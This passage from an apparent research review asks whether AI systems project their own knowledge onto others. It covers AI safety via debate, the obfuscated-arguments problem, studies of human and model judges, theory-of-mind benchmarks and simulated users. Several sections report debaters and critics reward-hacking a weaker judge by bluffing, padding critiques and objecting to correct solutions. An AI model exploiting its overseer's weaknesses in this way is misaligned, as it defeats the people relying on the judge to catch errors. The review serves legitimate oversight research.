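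A model can avoid obviously private signals and still judge which signals a stranger will understand by what seems natural to itself. Chirra and colleagues acknowledge that shared training data may help the programs coordinate, and note that people also rely on shared understanding when they cooperate with strangers. To test how much a model relies on its own sense of what is natural, researchers could train it to find an unusual signal natural, then ask it to write a program for a partner without that training. If the program uses the signal, the model is assuming that its partner shares its sense of what is natural.

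Cross-play between similar agents can't settle whether they are compatible with human play. The Off-Belief Learning agents had the highest cross-play score in the Hanabi table but the lowest score with the H-group bot. Pairing them with that bot is partly an unfair test, since nobody could be expected to guess an entire system of taught conventions. The same agents had the highest score in the table with the bots that imitate people. So whether they look compatible with human play depends heavily on which bot stands in for a person.

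Chirra and colleagues did not test their programs with people, and they caution against treating the results as evidence of safe or effective coordination with humans. The programs may well do better with people than older agents did, since language models learn from human writing and self-play agents in Hanabi saw no human games. But a bot with a cross-play score of nearly 21 averaged 9 with people in the board game club. The most useful test would include casual players who have never learned H-group conventions, and would record which partner they preferred as well as the score.

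## Debaters and critics whose judge does not reason as they do

A system that argues a case has to predict what will convince its audience. Developers may come to rely on such arguments, because AI systems increasingly produce work that people can't fully check on their own. In *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed that two AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question before a judge, who decides which is right. The judge can be a person or a weaker model, and may know far less than the debaters. Developers would train the debaters through self-play, rewarding the winner.

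The proposal depends on the premise that it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie. Suppose one debater claims that a long program is correct. The judge can't check all of it, but if the other debater points out that the program prints the wrong answer for the input 0, the judge only has to check that case. If the first debater disputes a step in that case, the debate narrows to that step, and so on until the remaining disagreement is small enough for the judge to settle.

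Irving and colleagues analysed an idealised version of debate with perfect debaters. In this version, a judge who can only make quick checks could settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. Without a second debater, the same judge could settle only problems whose solutions are quick to verify.

"AI Safety via Debate" also reports a small experiment in which the judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. The classifier named the right digit 59.4% of the time when the pixels were chosen at random, and 88.9% of the time when two debaters took turns choosing them. The debaters planned each move by testing possible continuations on the judge, so they didn't have to guess how it would react.

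A debater has to predict which steps the judge can check and which refutations the judge will accept. If it assumes the judge reasons as it does, it may skip a step that is obvious to it but not to the judge, or stop after a refutation that it finds decisive but the judge sees as just another assertion. Self-play could hide this mistake, because two copies of the same model find the same steps obvious and might not ask each other to explain them.

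### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

A debater who understands the judge perfectly can still lose while arguing for the truth. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described how this can happen in 2020 and called it the obfuscated-arguments problem. A dishonest debater makes a long argument containing a mistake that neither debater can find.

Suppose a debater claims that a certain 600-digit number is prime. The debater splits the possible divisors, from 2 up to the number's square root, into 1,000 ranges and claims that each range contains no divisor. The number is actually the product of two huge primes, so one of the 1,000 claims is false. The honest opponent has run a quick test that shows the number isn't prime but doesn't reveal a divisor. It knows that one claim is false, but finding out which would take far too long. If it challenges a claim at random, there is a 99.9% chance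 that the claim is true.

The opponent could say that there must be a mistake somewhere. But a dishonest debater could say the same about a long argument that is correct, and the judge couldn't tell the two apart. In this example the opponent could explain the quick test instead, but many questions have no such test, or have one the judge can't follow.

Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras offered a partial solution in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). One debater, the prover, breaks its argument into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, doesn't have to find the false one and only says how likely each claim is to be true. The prover then picks a claim and argues that its estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. In the example, the estimator could give every range a 99.9% chance of containing no divisor. If the claims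 were independent, the chance that all 1,000 are true would be

*0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 37%*

The estimator has cast serious doubt on the conclusion without locating the mistake. The prover doesn't know where the divisor is either, so it can't show that any particular estimate is wrong.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an honest debater can win this game without much more computation than its opponent, but only if the arguments are stable. An argument is stable if tiny changes to the estimates don't change the conclusion much. The argument about the 1,000 ranges isn't stable, since raising each estimate from 99.9% to 100% would turn a doubtful conclusion into a certain one. An honest prover therefore needs a more stable argument, which may not always exist.

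This problem is different from projection, since the honest debater in the example knows exactly why it can't convince the judge. The new protocol wouldn't prevent projection, because someone still has to judge the smallest claims, and a prover could misjudge which claims are simple enough.

### The same debates in front of people and models

The worry about projection matters most if judges respond differently to the same arguments. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested this with 507 people and eight language models in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Each debate concerned a pair of statements about science or technology. In one pair, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which limited an existing market. The false one was that it had only funded research and then dropped the idea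 as unworkable.

Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, with three turns of up to 100 words each, and did not know what the judge believed. In the supersonic debate, one side pointed out that the airliner Concorde began commercial service in 1976. The other replied that nobody can ban something that doesn't exist. Anyone who knows about Concorde will find the first point decisive. But participants couldn't look anything up, so those who had never heard of Concorde had to decide which debater to believe.

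In the main single-judge experiment, 92 people each read one debate, and their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. About 21% switched from wrong to right, and only 4% switched the other way. Another 80 people took part in consultancy, a comparison condition in which a single adviser argues for one answer, which may be wrong. Their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, while their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

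The debate group started about 10 points below the consultancy group, so it had more room to improve. With only 92 people, 57.6% is also not clearly better than the 50% expected from guessing. The debates corrected many more beliefs than they damaged, but people were still far from reliable afterward. Pooling several people's votes helped further.

Results varied widely across models. The table shows accuracy before and after debate for judges that the researchers had not told to hold any particular belief.

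| Judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the changes for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma were statistically significant. A developer who chose debaters by how much they helped Gemma would reject the ones that helped people here. So a debater tuned to a model judge may not help human judges.

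However, the comparison doesn't show that people and models reason differently. Most of the models were already accurate before the debates, so debating could do little except make them less accurate. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives the judge new information. They also tried to lower the models' starting accuracy by instructing half of them to hold a false belief about the topic. Debate then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's overall accuracy from 50.3% to 60.1%, but Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy still fell slightly. These judges may have been following their instructions more than changing their beliefs.

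An earlier study, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), found a similar benefit for people on more contentious questions. It asked 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half sceptical, to judge claims about the disease. Participants' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate, and went from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy. Those who started with the right answer kept it only 49% of the time when a consultant argued for the wrong one.

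Model judges did about as well as people in this study, with 69.8% accuracy after debate. Models that played people with particular backgrounds and beliefs reached 78.5%. But two judges can be equally accurate and still find different arguments convincing, so these results don't show that a model can replace a person as the judge when developers train a debater.

Participants in the COVID-19 study could also question the debaters. In principle this is a good defence against projection, since a judge can point out a step that a debater skipped. Nobody has isolated the effect of questioning on the human results. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) mention a preliminary test with model judges in which questions made no significant difference.

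### Judges that do not check the critic

Elasky and colleagues studied a simpler form of debate. One model, the proposer, solves a problem, and a critic says whether it agrees with the solution and why. A weaker model then decides whether the solution is correct. They used programming tasks and ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which require inferring a rule from examples of coloured grids. They again compared debate with consultancy, in which the proposer defends its solution without a critic.

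The table shows how much debate improved the judge's verdicts, on a measure that weights correct and incorrect solutions equally. It also shows how often the judge had done some checking of its own when it reached a correct verdict, and how often the critic objected to a correct solution.

| Critic and judge | Task | Gain from debate (points) | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate | Critic's decisions that were false objections |
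|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100% | 100% | 1.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 88% | 91% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3.5 122B, 35B | Code | 7.3 to 14.0 | 99% | 98% | 3.5% |
| gpt-oss 120B, 20B | Code | 1.4 | 82% | 31% | 3.0% |
| Qwen3.5 35B, Qwen3 4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% | 10.7% |

Debate helped in the first three pairs, mainly because the judges approved fewer wrong solutions. In the last two, the judges checked less once a critic had spoken, and debate made no significant difference. The critics in those pairs were also no better than the judges at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, so they had little to contribute. With only five pairs, it is hard to say which problem mattered more. The figures for how much the judges checked also rely on Claude Opus's labels of the transcripts, which no human verified.

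One debate with a gpt-oss judge closely resembles the example of the program that fails for the input 0. The program should have printed 1 for that input but printed 4. The critic pointed out this input but misstated the program's output. The judge then made a table in which the program had a special rule for 0, which it didn't have, and declared the solution correct with 99% confidence. The objection would have been enough for a judge that ran the program, but this judge didn't even trace it.

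A critic that had predicted this might have explained the program to the judge line by line. But the transcript doesn't show what the critic expected, so we can't tell whether it overestimated the judge or did its best with a judge it could not have convinced. A second chance to explain might not have helped, since in the three pairs where debate worked, removing all the speeches after the opening ones changed at most 6% of the verdicts.

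Critics also make mistakes. In the weakest pair, the critic objected to about one in six correct solutions. False objections were rarer in the puzzles, probably because a plausible rule violation is harder to invent when several worked examples are in view. With programs, a critic can easily describe the behaviour wrongly to a judge that isn't running the code.

Some critics repeated an objection after the proposer had answered it. In one puzzle, the critic misread a 6 in the proposer's grid as a 7, and still insisted on the 7 after the proposer quoted the row again. In a programming task, a critic left out a line when it traced the code, and repeated the faulty trace after the proposer pointed this out. These critics relied too heavily on their own reading, but their mistake was about the solution, so it isn't evidence that they were wrong about the judge.

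### Do debaters misjudge their judges?

Debaters seem to overestimate their chances of winning. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025), ten models held 60 debates on policy questions. After each speech, the model privately estimated its chance of winning. Since one side wins each debate, well-calibrated estimates should average 50%, but these averaged 72.9% after the opening speeches and 83.3% at the end. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides finished with an estimate above 75%.

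Projection could explain this, since a debater that finds its own arguments convincing and assumes the judge will too should expect to win. But a model might also be overconfident in general, or tend to give numbers around 70 or 80 when asked for its confidence. College debaters in a 2007 study cited by Prasad and Nguyen put their chances of winning at 65% on average.

In debates between identical models, debaters who were told that their opponent was equally capable still put their chances of winning at 64.1% at the start and 75.2% at the end. If they had assumed that their opponent would argue as well as they did, they would have correctly said 50%. So if these models were projecting their own reasoning onto the judge, they were not projecting it enough onto the opponent. A prompt to consider why the opponent might win limited the rise to about 3 points, from 67.0% to 70.1%, but did not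 lower the starting estimate.

There is also good evidence that debaters pay attention to who is judging. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, recorded four models' views on 145 moral and other subjective questions. They then described to each model a judge likely to disagree with it and let the model choose which side to argue. For example, a model that put duty before retribution might face a judge described as vindictive. The models switched sides far more often when they had this description than when they had none. A debater that assumed every judge shared its views would have had no reason to switch.

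The experiment tested only which side the debaters chose, though, and choosing a side that a judge will like is easier than explaining a hard point to that judge. The model that judged the debates wasn't playing the described person, so the results can't show whether the debaters' adaptation would have worked.

The models were also more persuasive when they argued for what they believed, perhaps because they are better at finding arguments that convince themselves. But the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, may have mostly shared their opinions, which would have helped them win when defending those opinions even without better arguments. In one of the formats, it picked the same side of a given question about 85% of the time, whichever models were arguing.

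There is no direct evidence that debaters project their own reasoning onto judges. The experiments measure whether judges reach the right answer, which side debaters choose and how confident they are. None includes an own-state test of a debater.

To run such a test, an experimenter could show a critic a short, correct objection and ask how likely a particular judge is to accept it. In a second run, the critic would also see a full explanation that the judge will never see. The critic should know in both runs that the objection is correct, because a judge may be more likely to accept a correct objection than a wrong one. If the explanation raises the critic's estimate, the critic is treating its own understanding as the judge's.

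### Training debaters on a judge

A debater can also learn about a judge by trial and error, without imagining itself as the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Google DeepMind trained a model on maths problems with a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, as the judge. The main danger in this kind of training is reward hacking, in which a model learns to exploit the judge's mistakes instead of solving the problems.

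In the comparison condition, the model wrote a solution and received a reward based on how often the judge accepted it. Its accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% and then declined while its reward kept rising, because it had learned to make wrong answers look right to this judge. In the debate condition, the same model also played a critic that argued against each solution, and the critic gained whatever the solver lost. Accuracy then peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level for much longer. Training with the true answers as the reward reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between the comparison condition and training on true answers.

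The improvement at the peak was small, but the stability is valuable. On tasks without an answer key, developers can't see when accuracy starts to fall, so they don't know when to stop training.

The critic learned to exploit the judge too. In early experiments it wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won almost every time. The researchers stopped this by limiting critiques to between 50 and 150 words, and they think critics would normally learn to exploit the judge without a restriction of this kind. When they made the judge weaker, the critic relied mostly on bluffing, and the judge often believed it. Letting the solver reply to the critic restored most of the lost accuracy.

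A critic that wins with an objection it could itself recognize as flawed has learned what works on this judge, perhaps without forming any explicit belief about the judge. This is the opposite of projection, in which the critic would use its own standards to predict the judge's response. Training on a judge can therefore make a debater both less prone to projection and less honest. Kenton and colleagues found that by the end of training, even critics instructed to confirm correct solutions rarely did so, because objecting earned them more reward.

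The word limit prevents a critic from overwhelming the judge, but it could also force the critic to write as if the judge already understood. A judge who doesn't find a step obvious needs a longer explanation, and a critic with 100 words may not have room for one.

In another experiment, the researchers used the true answers to train the critic. It learned to say accurately whether a solution was correct, but improved only slowly when its task was to convince the judge, Flash Lite, of the right verdict. Recognising a mistake is a different skill from getting the judge to recognise it. The critic may have struggled because it assumed the judge understood the solutions as it did, or it may have understood the judge well but faced one that was stubborn or inconsistent. Kenton and colleagues favour the second explanation.

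Training a model to write solutions that a weaker model can check is similarly limited because what the model learns depends on the checker. The critics in the DeepMind experiments learned what convinces Flash Lite. No people judged their debates, so it is unknown whether those critics would explain a mistake well to a person, or would leave out what a person needs and include points that persuade only Flash Lite.

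## Assistants that misjudge what another person knows

An assistant that explains something also has to allow for what its listener doesn't know. Suppose a packet of ibuprofen carries a warning about ACE inhibitors, a common type of blood pressure drug, and a patient who takes one doesn't know the term. An assistant might correctly state that the patient doesn't know it, predict that the patient won't realize the warning applies to them, and explain the warning in words the patient can follow. These are separate abilities, and a model can be excellent at the first but poor at the other two.

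### Predicting what an uninformed person will do

*SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tested the first two abilities with 1,147 two-sentence stories. In one, Mary picks up a can of crisps that has mould in it and walks to the supermarket cashier. Models had to say whether Mary is aware of the mould, whether she will pay for the can or report the mould, and whether paying was reasonable.

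GPT-5, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and several other large models answered the first question correctly more than 95% of the time, but did at least 30% worse on the second, which asked them to predict behaviour. Of the 21 models tested, only OpenAI's o1-preview scored above 80% on the second question.

Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, found that Llama 3.1 8B recognised what the character knew in 99.4% of the stories but predicted the character's behaviour correctly in only 28.9%. In the other 71% or so, it expected the character to act on facts the character didn't have. The curse of knowledge would produce this pattern, whereas guessing between the two options would give about 50% accuracy.

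Reminding the model of the character's mental state raised its accuracy at predicting behaviour to 63.2%. The model could evidently use this information but often failed to do so unprompted. Showing it solved examples raised that accuracy to 66.0%, but lowered its accuracy at judging whether the behaviour was reasonable from 26.2% to 14.0%. Saxena and colleagues tested only three fairly small models, so larger ones may respond differently.

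*Are LLMs Smarter Than Chimpanzees?* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 500 longer stories adapted from human-written fiction. In one, a man throws a stick for his dog, and the dog finds an injured person deep in the bushes. The man can't see this and calls the dog. Models had to predict whether he would look for the dog or phone for help.

Two people who each answered 50 questions scored 92%. The best models were Claude Opus 4.5 (69%), Gemini 3 Pro (67%) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (66%), followed by GPT-5.4 (61%) and GPT-5 (58%). GPT-4o scored 49%, and open-weight models from the Llama 3, Qwen3, DeepSeek and Kimi K2.5 families scored between 47% and 57%. Most of these models have successors that the study did not test. More reasoning hardly helped GPT-5, which scored 57% at low effort and 58% at high effort. Size made little difference either, as Llama 3.1 8B scored 51% and the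 70B version scored 55%.

Telling the models to pay attention to what the character knows raised their accuracy by an average of 14.8 points, and the best score reached 85%. Yang and colleagues see this as a sign that models do not yet understand how actions depend on knowledge. But a short instruction can't teach a model much, so some models probably understood this already and did not recognise that the question required it. They may also have followed a convention of fiction. Writers rarely put an injured person in the bushes for no reason, so a model might expect the man to find that person soon.

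### Characters who repeat what they could not hear

In the role-play study described earlier, Zhang used the twin scenes to separate leaks from lucky guesses:

*net use = share of replies that mention the scene's own fact − share that mention the twin's fact*

Suppose one scene hides a mirror in a warehouse and its twin hides an envelope in a car park. If 75% of replies in the first scene mention the mirror or the warehouse, and 3% mention the envelope or the car park, net use is the difference, 72 percentage points. A character who always guessed the warehouse would be right in the first scene and wrong in the second, so its average net use across the two scenes would be zero.

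This is an own-state test only if the character learns nothing from the speech, so Zhang excluded foreign words that look or sound like their English equivalents. If we treat the reply as the model's estimate of what the character would say, net use is roughly an average *w*, expressed as a percentage, and should be 0.

The 11 open-weight models averaged 72.2 points when the speech was in English but inaudible, and 67 when the character didn't speak the language. Every model was above 45 points in both cases. One character played by Gemma 4 31B described speech it couldn't hear as "Some drunken rambling about losing a glove in a sewer".

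Most models recognized that the character couldn't hear. When asked directly, nine of the 11 answered correctly in at least 87% of scenes. Phi-4 and Nemotron 3 Nano did so in only 34% and 54%, so misreading the scene explains part of their leaks. Models also leaked when the companion's question didn't invite it. When the companion asked only whether the character had caught what was said, net use was still 52.7 points.

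Facts hidden from the characters also influenced what they did. Four of the models chose where their character would search for something. Changing the hidden location from one place to the other raised the share of characters who searched the second place by 49 to 63 percentage points, even though they had no way to know the location.

Zhang also tested six proprietary models and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a large open-weight model. The first two columns of figures below show net use in the main format, when the companion asked what was said. The last column shows net use for inaudible speech in a second format, before and after Zhang changed its instructions, character description, data layout and question to match the main one.

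| Model | Unknown language | Inaudible speech | Inaudible speech, second format before / after changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 0.0 / 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 26.0 | 8.0 | 0.5 / 13.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.6 | 9.0 | 0.0 / 21.4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| Grok 4.7 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 71.2 | 78.3 | 6.2 / 67.2 |

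Five of the six proprietary models leaked little in the main format. About 99% of the time, they still passed on what the character was able to understand, so they weren't avoiding leaks simply by withholding everything.

For some models, though, small changes in format determined whether they leaked speech that a character could not hear. In the second format, Gemma 4 31B leaked no inaudible speech until Zhang changed the layout of the scene data, which raised net use to 62 points. For Qwen3.8 27B, changing only the character description raised net use from 9 to 68 points. Neither change affected what the character could hear. These models may have learned not to leak inaudible speech in certain formats without learning to keep track of what a character knows.

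Larger models did not reliably leak less. In the Qwen3.5 family, net use for unknown languages rose from 13.9 points at 0.8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model's network) to 82.7 at 9 billion. In the Gemma 4 family, it rose from 12.8 points in the smallest model to 69.7 at 12 billion, then fell to 45.7 at 31 billion. The smallest models may leak less partly because they understand less of the hidden speech.

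Reasoning before answering helped only some models. Across seven open-weight models, it changed net use by an average of 0.8 points for unknown languages. For inaudible speech, it lowered net use by an average of 8.5 points, almost entirely because Qwen3.8 27B dropped from 73 to 18. GLM-4.7-Flash got worse, with its net use for unknown languages rising from 63 to 89 points. Claude Sonnet 5.5's net use fell from 26 points with low reasoning effort to 3 with high effort.

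Zhang suggests that the leaks come partly from fiction, which often tells readers what foreign speech means or what a character failed to notice. When the open-weight models wrote a character's line as the scene's author instead of playing the character, they leaked almost as much (76 points against 82 for unknown languages). On this account, the model writes as a narrator who knows everything and doesn't limit the character's knowledge, rather than imagining itself in the character's place. The leaks stopped when the models saw only what the character could perceive, but that would happen under either explanation.

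### One question from a patient and a doctor

Unlike these characters, real users can learn during the conversation. In *KNOWSIM*, Lee, Jin and colleagues (2026) built a simulated user to test how well assistants adapt as users learn. KnowSim divides each topic into concepts and records which ones a person has to understand before others. It also keeps a knowledge state, which scores the user's grasp of each concept from 0 (unaware) to 3 (knows it well).

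A clear explanation raises the user's understanding of a concept by one step, but only if the user understands its prerequisites well enough. Naming a concept without explaining it can only make the user aware of it. Too many unfamiliar concepts at once overload the user and slow learning.

In an example from the paper, a patient and a doctor both ask for the signs that a follicular lymphoma, usually a slow-growing blood cancer, has turned into a more aggressive type. Suppose the topic has four concepts: what a lymphoma is, how one can transform, and two signs of transformation. The signs make sense only to someone who understands transformation, which requires knowing what a lymphoma is. The patient starts at 0 on all four concepts, and the doctor at 3 on the first two and 2 on the signs. The assistant then explains both signs clearly, but nothing else.

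KnowSim's first measure, knowledge gain, is the total number of steps a user moves up. The doctor moves up one step on each sign and gains 2, while the patient gains 0 because they lack the prerequisites.

The second measure, delivery calibration, combines the share of explained concepts that the user absorbs (precision) with the share of concepts the user was ready to learn that they absorb (recall):

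*calibration = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)*

The doctor was ready for both signs and absorbed both, so precision, recall and calibration are all 1. The patient was ready only to learn what a lymphoma is, which the assistant didn't explain, so calibration is 0. If the assistant had explained only what a lymphoma is, calibration would have been 0 for the doctor and 1 for the patient.

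The third measure, cognitive overload, divides the mental load of each turn by the user's capacity, caps the result at 1, and averages across turns. If each sign adds 3 units of load for the patient and 1 for the doctor, and both have a capacity of 4, the patient scores 1 and the doctor 0.5.

Lee and colleagues checked KnowSim against 705 sessions in which people with different levels of knowledge discussed maths problems or specialist questions with an assistant. The sessions compared either models or teaching strategies. Where people's results clearly favoured one model or strategy over another, KnowSim's results favoured the same one in 27 of 37 maths comparisons (73%) and 26 of 35 specialist-question comparisons (74%).

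KnowSim was most reliable for novices, matching people in 23 of 25 comparisons. For people with intermediate maths knowledge, it did no better than chance. It had only a small advantage over a simpler simulator without an evolving knowledge state. On overall conversation quality, the only measure both could produce, KnowSim matched people in 17 of 22 comparisons and the simpler simulator in 16.

The researchers then used KnowSim to test nine assistants. The table shows six of them, with their average rank (lower is better) across knowledge gain, calibration, overload and conversation quality.

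| Model | Knowledge gain, novices | Overload, novices | Rank, novices | Rank, intermediate | Rank, advanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.2 | 0.875 | 3.25 | 4.75 | 1.75 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14.3 | 0.882 | 3.25 | 2.50 | 3.00 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 15.1 | 0.936 | 3.25 | 5.75 | 6.00 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 15.5 | 0.945 | 4.00 | 4.25 | 4.25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12.9 | 0.877 | 4.75 | 5.00 | 3.50 |
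| GPT-5.4 | 14.9 | 0.940 | 5.50 | 5.50 | 7.75 |

The best model depends on the user's level. DeepSeek V4 taught novices the most, but it also overloaded them more than almost any other model. Gemini 3.1 Pro was best for advanced users and ranked sixth at teaching novices. But Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 were both among the best for novices by average rank and also did well with advanced users, so a developer might not need a different model for each group.

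The ranking for advanced users is less certain, because they had little left to learn (no model raised their knowledge by more than 0.7 steps on average) and KnowSim matched real people less consistently at that level. The top two models overall were Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the study also used a Claude model to rate conversation quality and a Gemini model to play the simulated users. The researchers checked their candidate raters for self-preference, but a simulated user might also find explanations from a related model easier to follow.

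### Checking whether the user has understood

An assistant can find out some of what a user knows by asking. Linguists call the knowledge that people in a conversation share "common ground" and the work of establishing it "grounding". People do this by asking what someone meant, asking for more detail, or confirming that they have understood.

Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, took conversations in which a person taught, supported or tried to persuade someone, and had GPT-3.5 write that person's next message at each point. The model's messages were 77.5% less likely than the person's to check or show understanding, for example by asking a clarifying question. In one English lesson, a student said she was the leader of her class, like a president or mayor. The teacher asked whether she meant a head girl, but the model congratulated her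 and moved on.

In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in logs of real conversations with assistants. Users asked 16 times as many follow-up questions as the assistants did, and sought clarification three times as often (6% of turns against 2%).

The second comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because users and assistants have different roles. In a separate set of conversations, people playing the assistant also sought clarification in only 2% of turns. These conversations covered narrower tasks, so the rates aren't directly comparable either. AI assistants differed more clearly from people in how often they gave more than the user had reasonably asked for, which was 45% of turns compared with 5%. Users also had to correct misunderstandings in 18% of their turns with AI assistants, but only 3% with people.

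The same researchers built a test from 1,740 real opening requests. Some, such as one that read only "I need to remove a heart", required the model to ask a question before it could give a useful answer. The models scored 23% on average. They correctly went ahead in 96% of cases that needed no question, but asked the right kind of question in only 2% of cases that needed one. The reasoning model o3-mini scored 25%, about the same as GPT-4o. These models are old, and current ones may ask more often.

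More recent work takes a broader view of the problem. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) examines whether an assistant with memory still acts on what it and the user agreed on in an earlier session. *Is That Clear?* (2026) points out that checking understanding also affects how people judge an assistant, so the information gained isn't its only value.

An assistant can't rely on users to ask for what they need, because novices may not know what they are missing. He, McCracken and colleagues (2026), in *Touching or Chatting*, interviewed 12 blind or low-vision people who used a GPT-5.2 assistant to explore unfamiliar types of chart. Participants said it was hard to ask useful questions without first understanding how the chart worked. Most preferred having a chart they could touch in addition to text and the assistant, but the tactile chart did not improve their scores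 on questions about a new dataset.

### A complete answer whoever is asking

Assistants may fail to adapt to what a person knows because of how they were trained, which has little to do with projection. Raters comparing two responses tend to prefer a long, complete answer to a question. An assistant trained on these preferences could give everyone the same full answer without estimating what anyone knows.

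Some direct evidence for this comes from UltraFeedback, a synthetic preference dataset in which questions appeared in 13.8% of preferred answers and 18.4% of rejected ones. When Shaikh and colleagues trained a model on these preferences, the timing of its questions and acknowledgements matched people's less and less. It asked fewer follow-up questions, but not fewer clarifying ones. The previous stage of training, on examples of good answers, had no clear effect.

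KnowSim's results also suggest that assistants give similar answers to everyone. With novices, 65% of the concepts assistants explained were too advanced or came when the user was overloaded. With advanced users, 89% were concepts the user already knew. An assistant that assumed everyone knew as much as it does would skip too much for novices, but have no reason to explain the basics to advanced users. A habit of giving complete answers would produce both results. The figure for advanced users is a little misleading, however, because nearly any explanation is redundant for someone who already knows most of the topic.

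Other results need a different explanation. In the story about the mouldy crisps, "she will report it" is no more complete an answer than "she will pay", yet many models chose it. In *Grounding Gaps*, telling GPT-3.5 to ask more questions raised the share of its messages with follow-up questions from 11% to 42%, above the 28% for people. But it still often asked them at the wrong moments, so it had not become much better at noticing when someone might have misunderstood.

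The habit of giving complete answers probably explains much of how assistants talk to users, while the story predictions look more like projection. An own-state test could show whether projection also affects explanations. An experimenter would give an assistant extra technical notes that the user hasn't seen and that don't change the right answer, then ask it to explain the topic and estimate how many beginners would follow the explanation. If the assistant skipped more steps and gave a higher estimate after reading the notes, it would be projecting its new knowledge onto beginners. The habit of giving complete answers might make it write more after reading the notes, but would give it no reason to raise its estimate.

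### Simulated users who know too much

Developers often test assistants on users played by another language model, and these simulated users can have the same problem. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?*, asked models to play survey respondents who had never heard of certain products and organisations. They paired each real item with an invented one of similar form, for example matching "Psyllium husk", a food supplement, with "Psyllyer humb".

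The simulated respondents never claimed to know the real items when asked, but they rated real items with a good record 0.32 points higher than the invented counterparts on a seven-point scale. The gap ranged from 0.19 to 0.41 points across the five models tested (three versions of GPT-5.6 and two of Gemini 3.5 Flash).

For items with a bad record, the average gap was close to zero because two opposite effects nearly cancelled out. Respondents rated real household chemicals 0.57 points lower than their twins when asked about the hazard the chemicals were known for. They rated real brands with a bad record 0.63 points higher than invented ones when asked about buying them. The model's knowledge of an item seems to have affected some ratings, and the familiarity of the name seems to have affected others.

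This is close to an own-state test, but it is less well controlled than the role-play scenes because the names themselves differ. A person who has never heard of psyllium might still trust "psyllium husk" more than "Psyllyer humb", perhaps because "husk" is a real word. The researchers had no ratings from uninformed people to rule this out.

Simulated learners can also be too capable. In *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud*, Borchers, Vie and Azevedo (2026) compared GPT-4.1's imitations of chemistry students with 630 remarks by real students thinking aloud as they solved problems. The imitations were more coherent and less varied than the real remarks, and these differences grew when the model had more information about the problem. The model also consistently overestimated how well the students would do. *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (2026) argues that describing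 a user in the prompt doesn't limit what the model knows, and that the simulator itself has to impose the limits, as KnowSim does.

Simulated users with too much knowledge make assistants look better than they are. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) found that simulated users give more specific details than real customers do. One simulator included nearly twice as many items such as order numbers in each message. Real customers also write short messages 29% of the time, against 1% for GPT-4o, which leaves the assistant with more to work out. Testing with these simulators resembles self-play, where an agent never meets a partner who misses its signals. An assistant can pass the test despite leaving out a step that a real beginner would need, because the simulated user already knows it.

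## Whether these are one failure or several

In all five areas, an AI system's output can stay close to what the system itself would think, know or do, even when someone else's response is what matters. If these errors have a single cause, a remedy that works in one area should work in the others. The argument for a single cause has four premises:

1. The system needs an estimate of how another mind will respond.
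2. It supplies its own response instead.
3. Its error grows with the difference between the two minds.
4. Changing what the system knows or prefers changes its estimate, although the other mind stays the same.

A system that relies on its own response to predict another mind's will make larger errors about minds that differ more from it. For the programmer with a *w* of 0.5, the error grows by 5 points if the beginner's rating moves 10 points further from the programmer's and the other evidence stays just as accurate.

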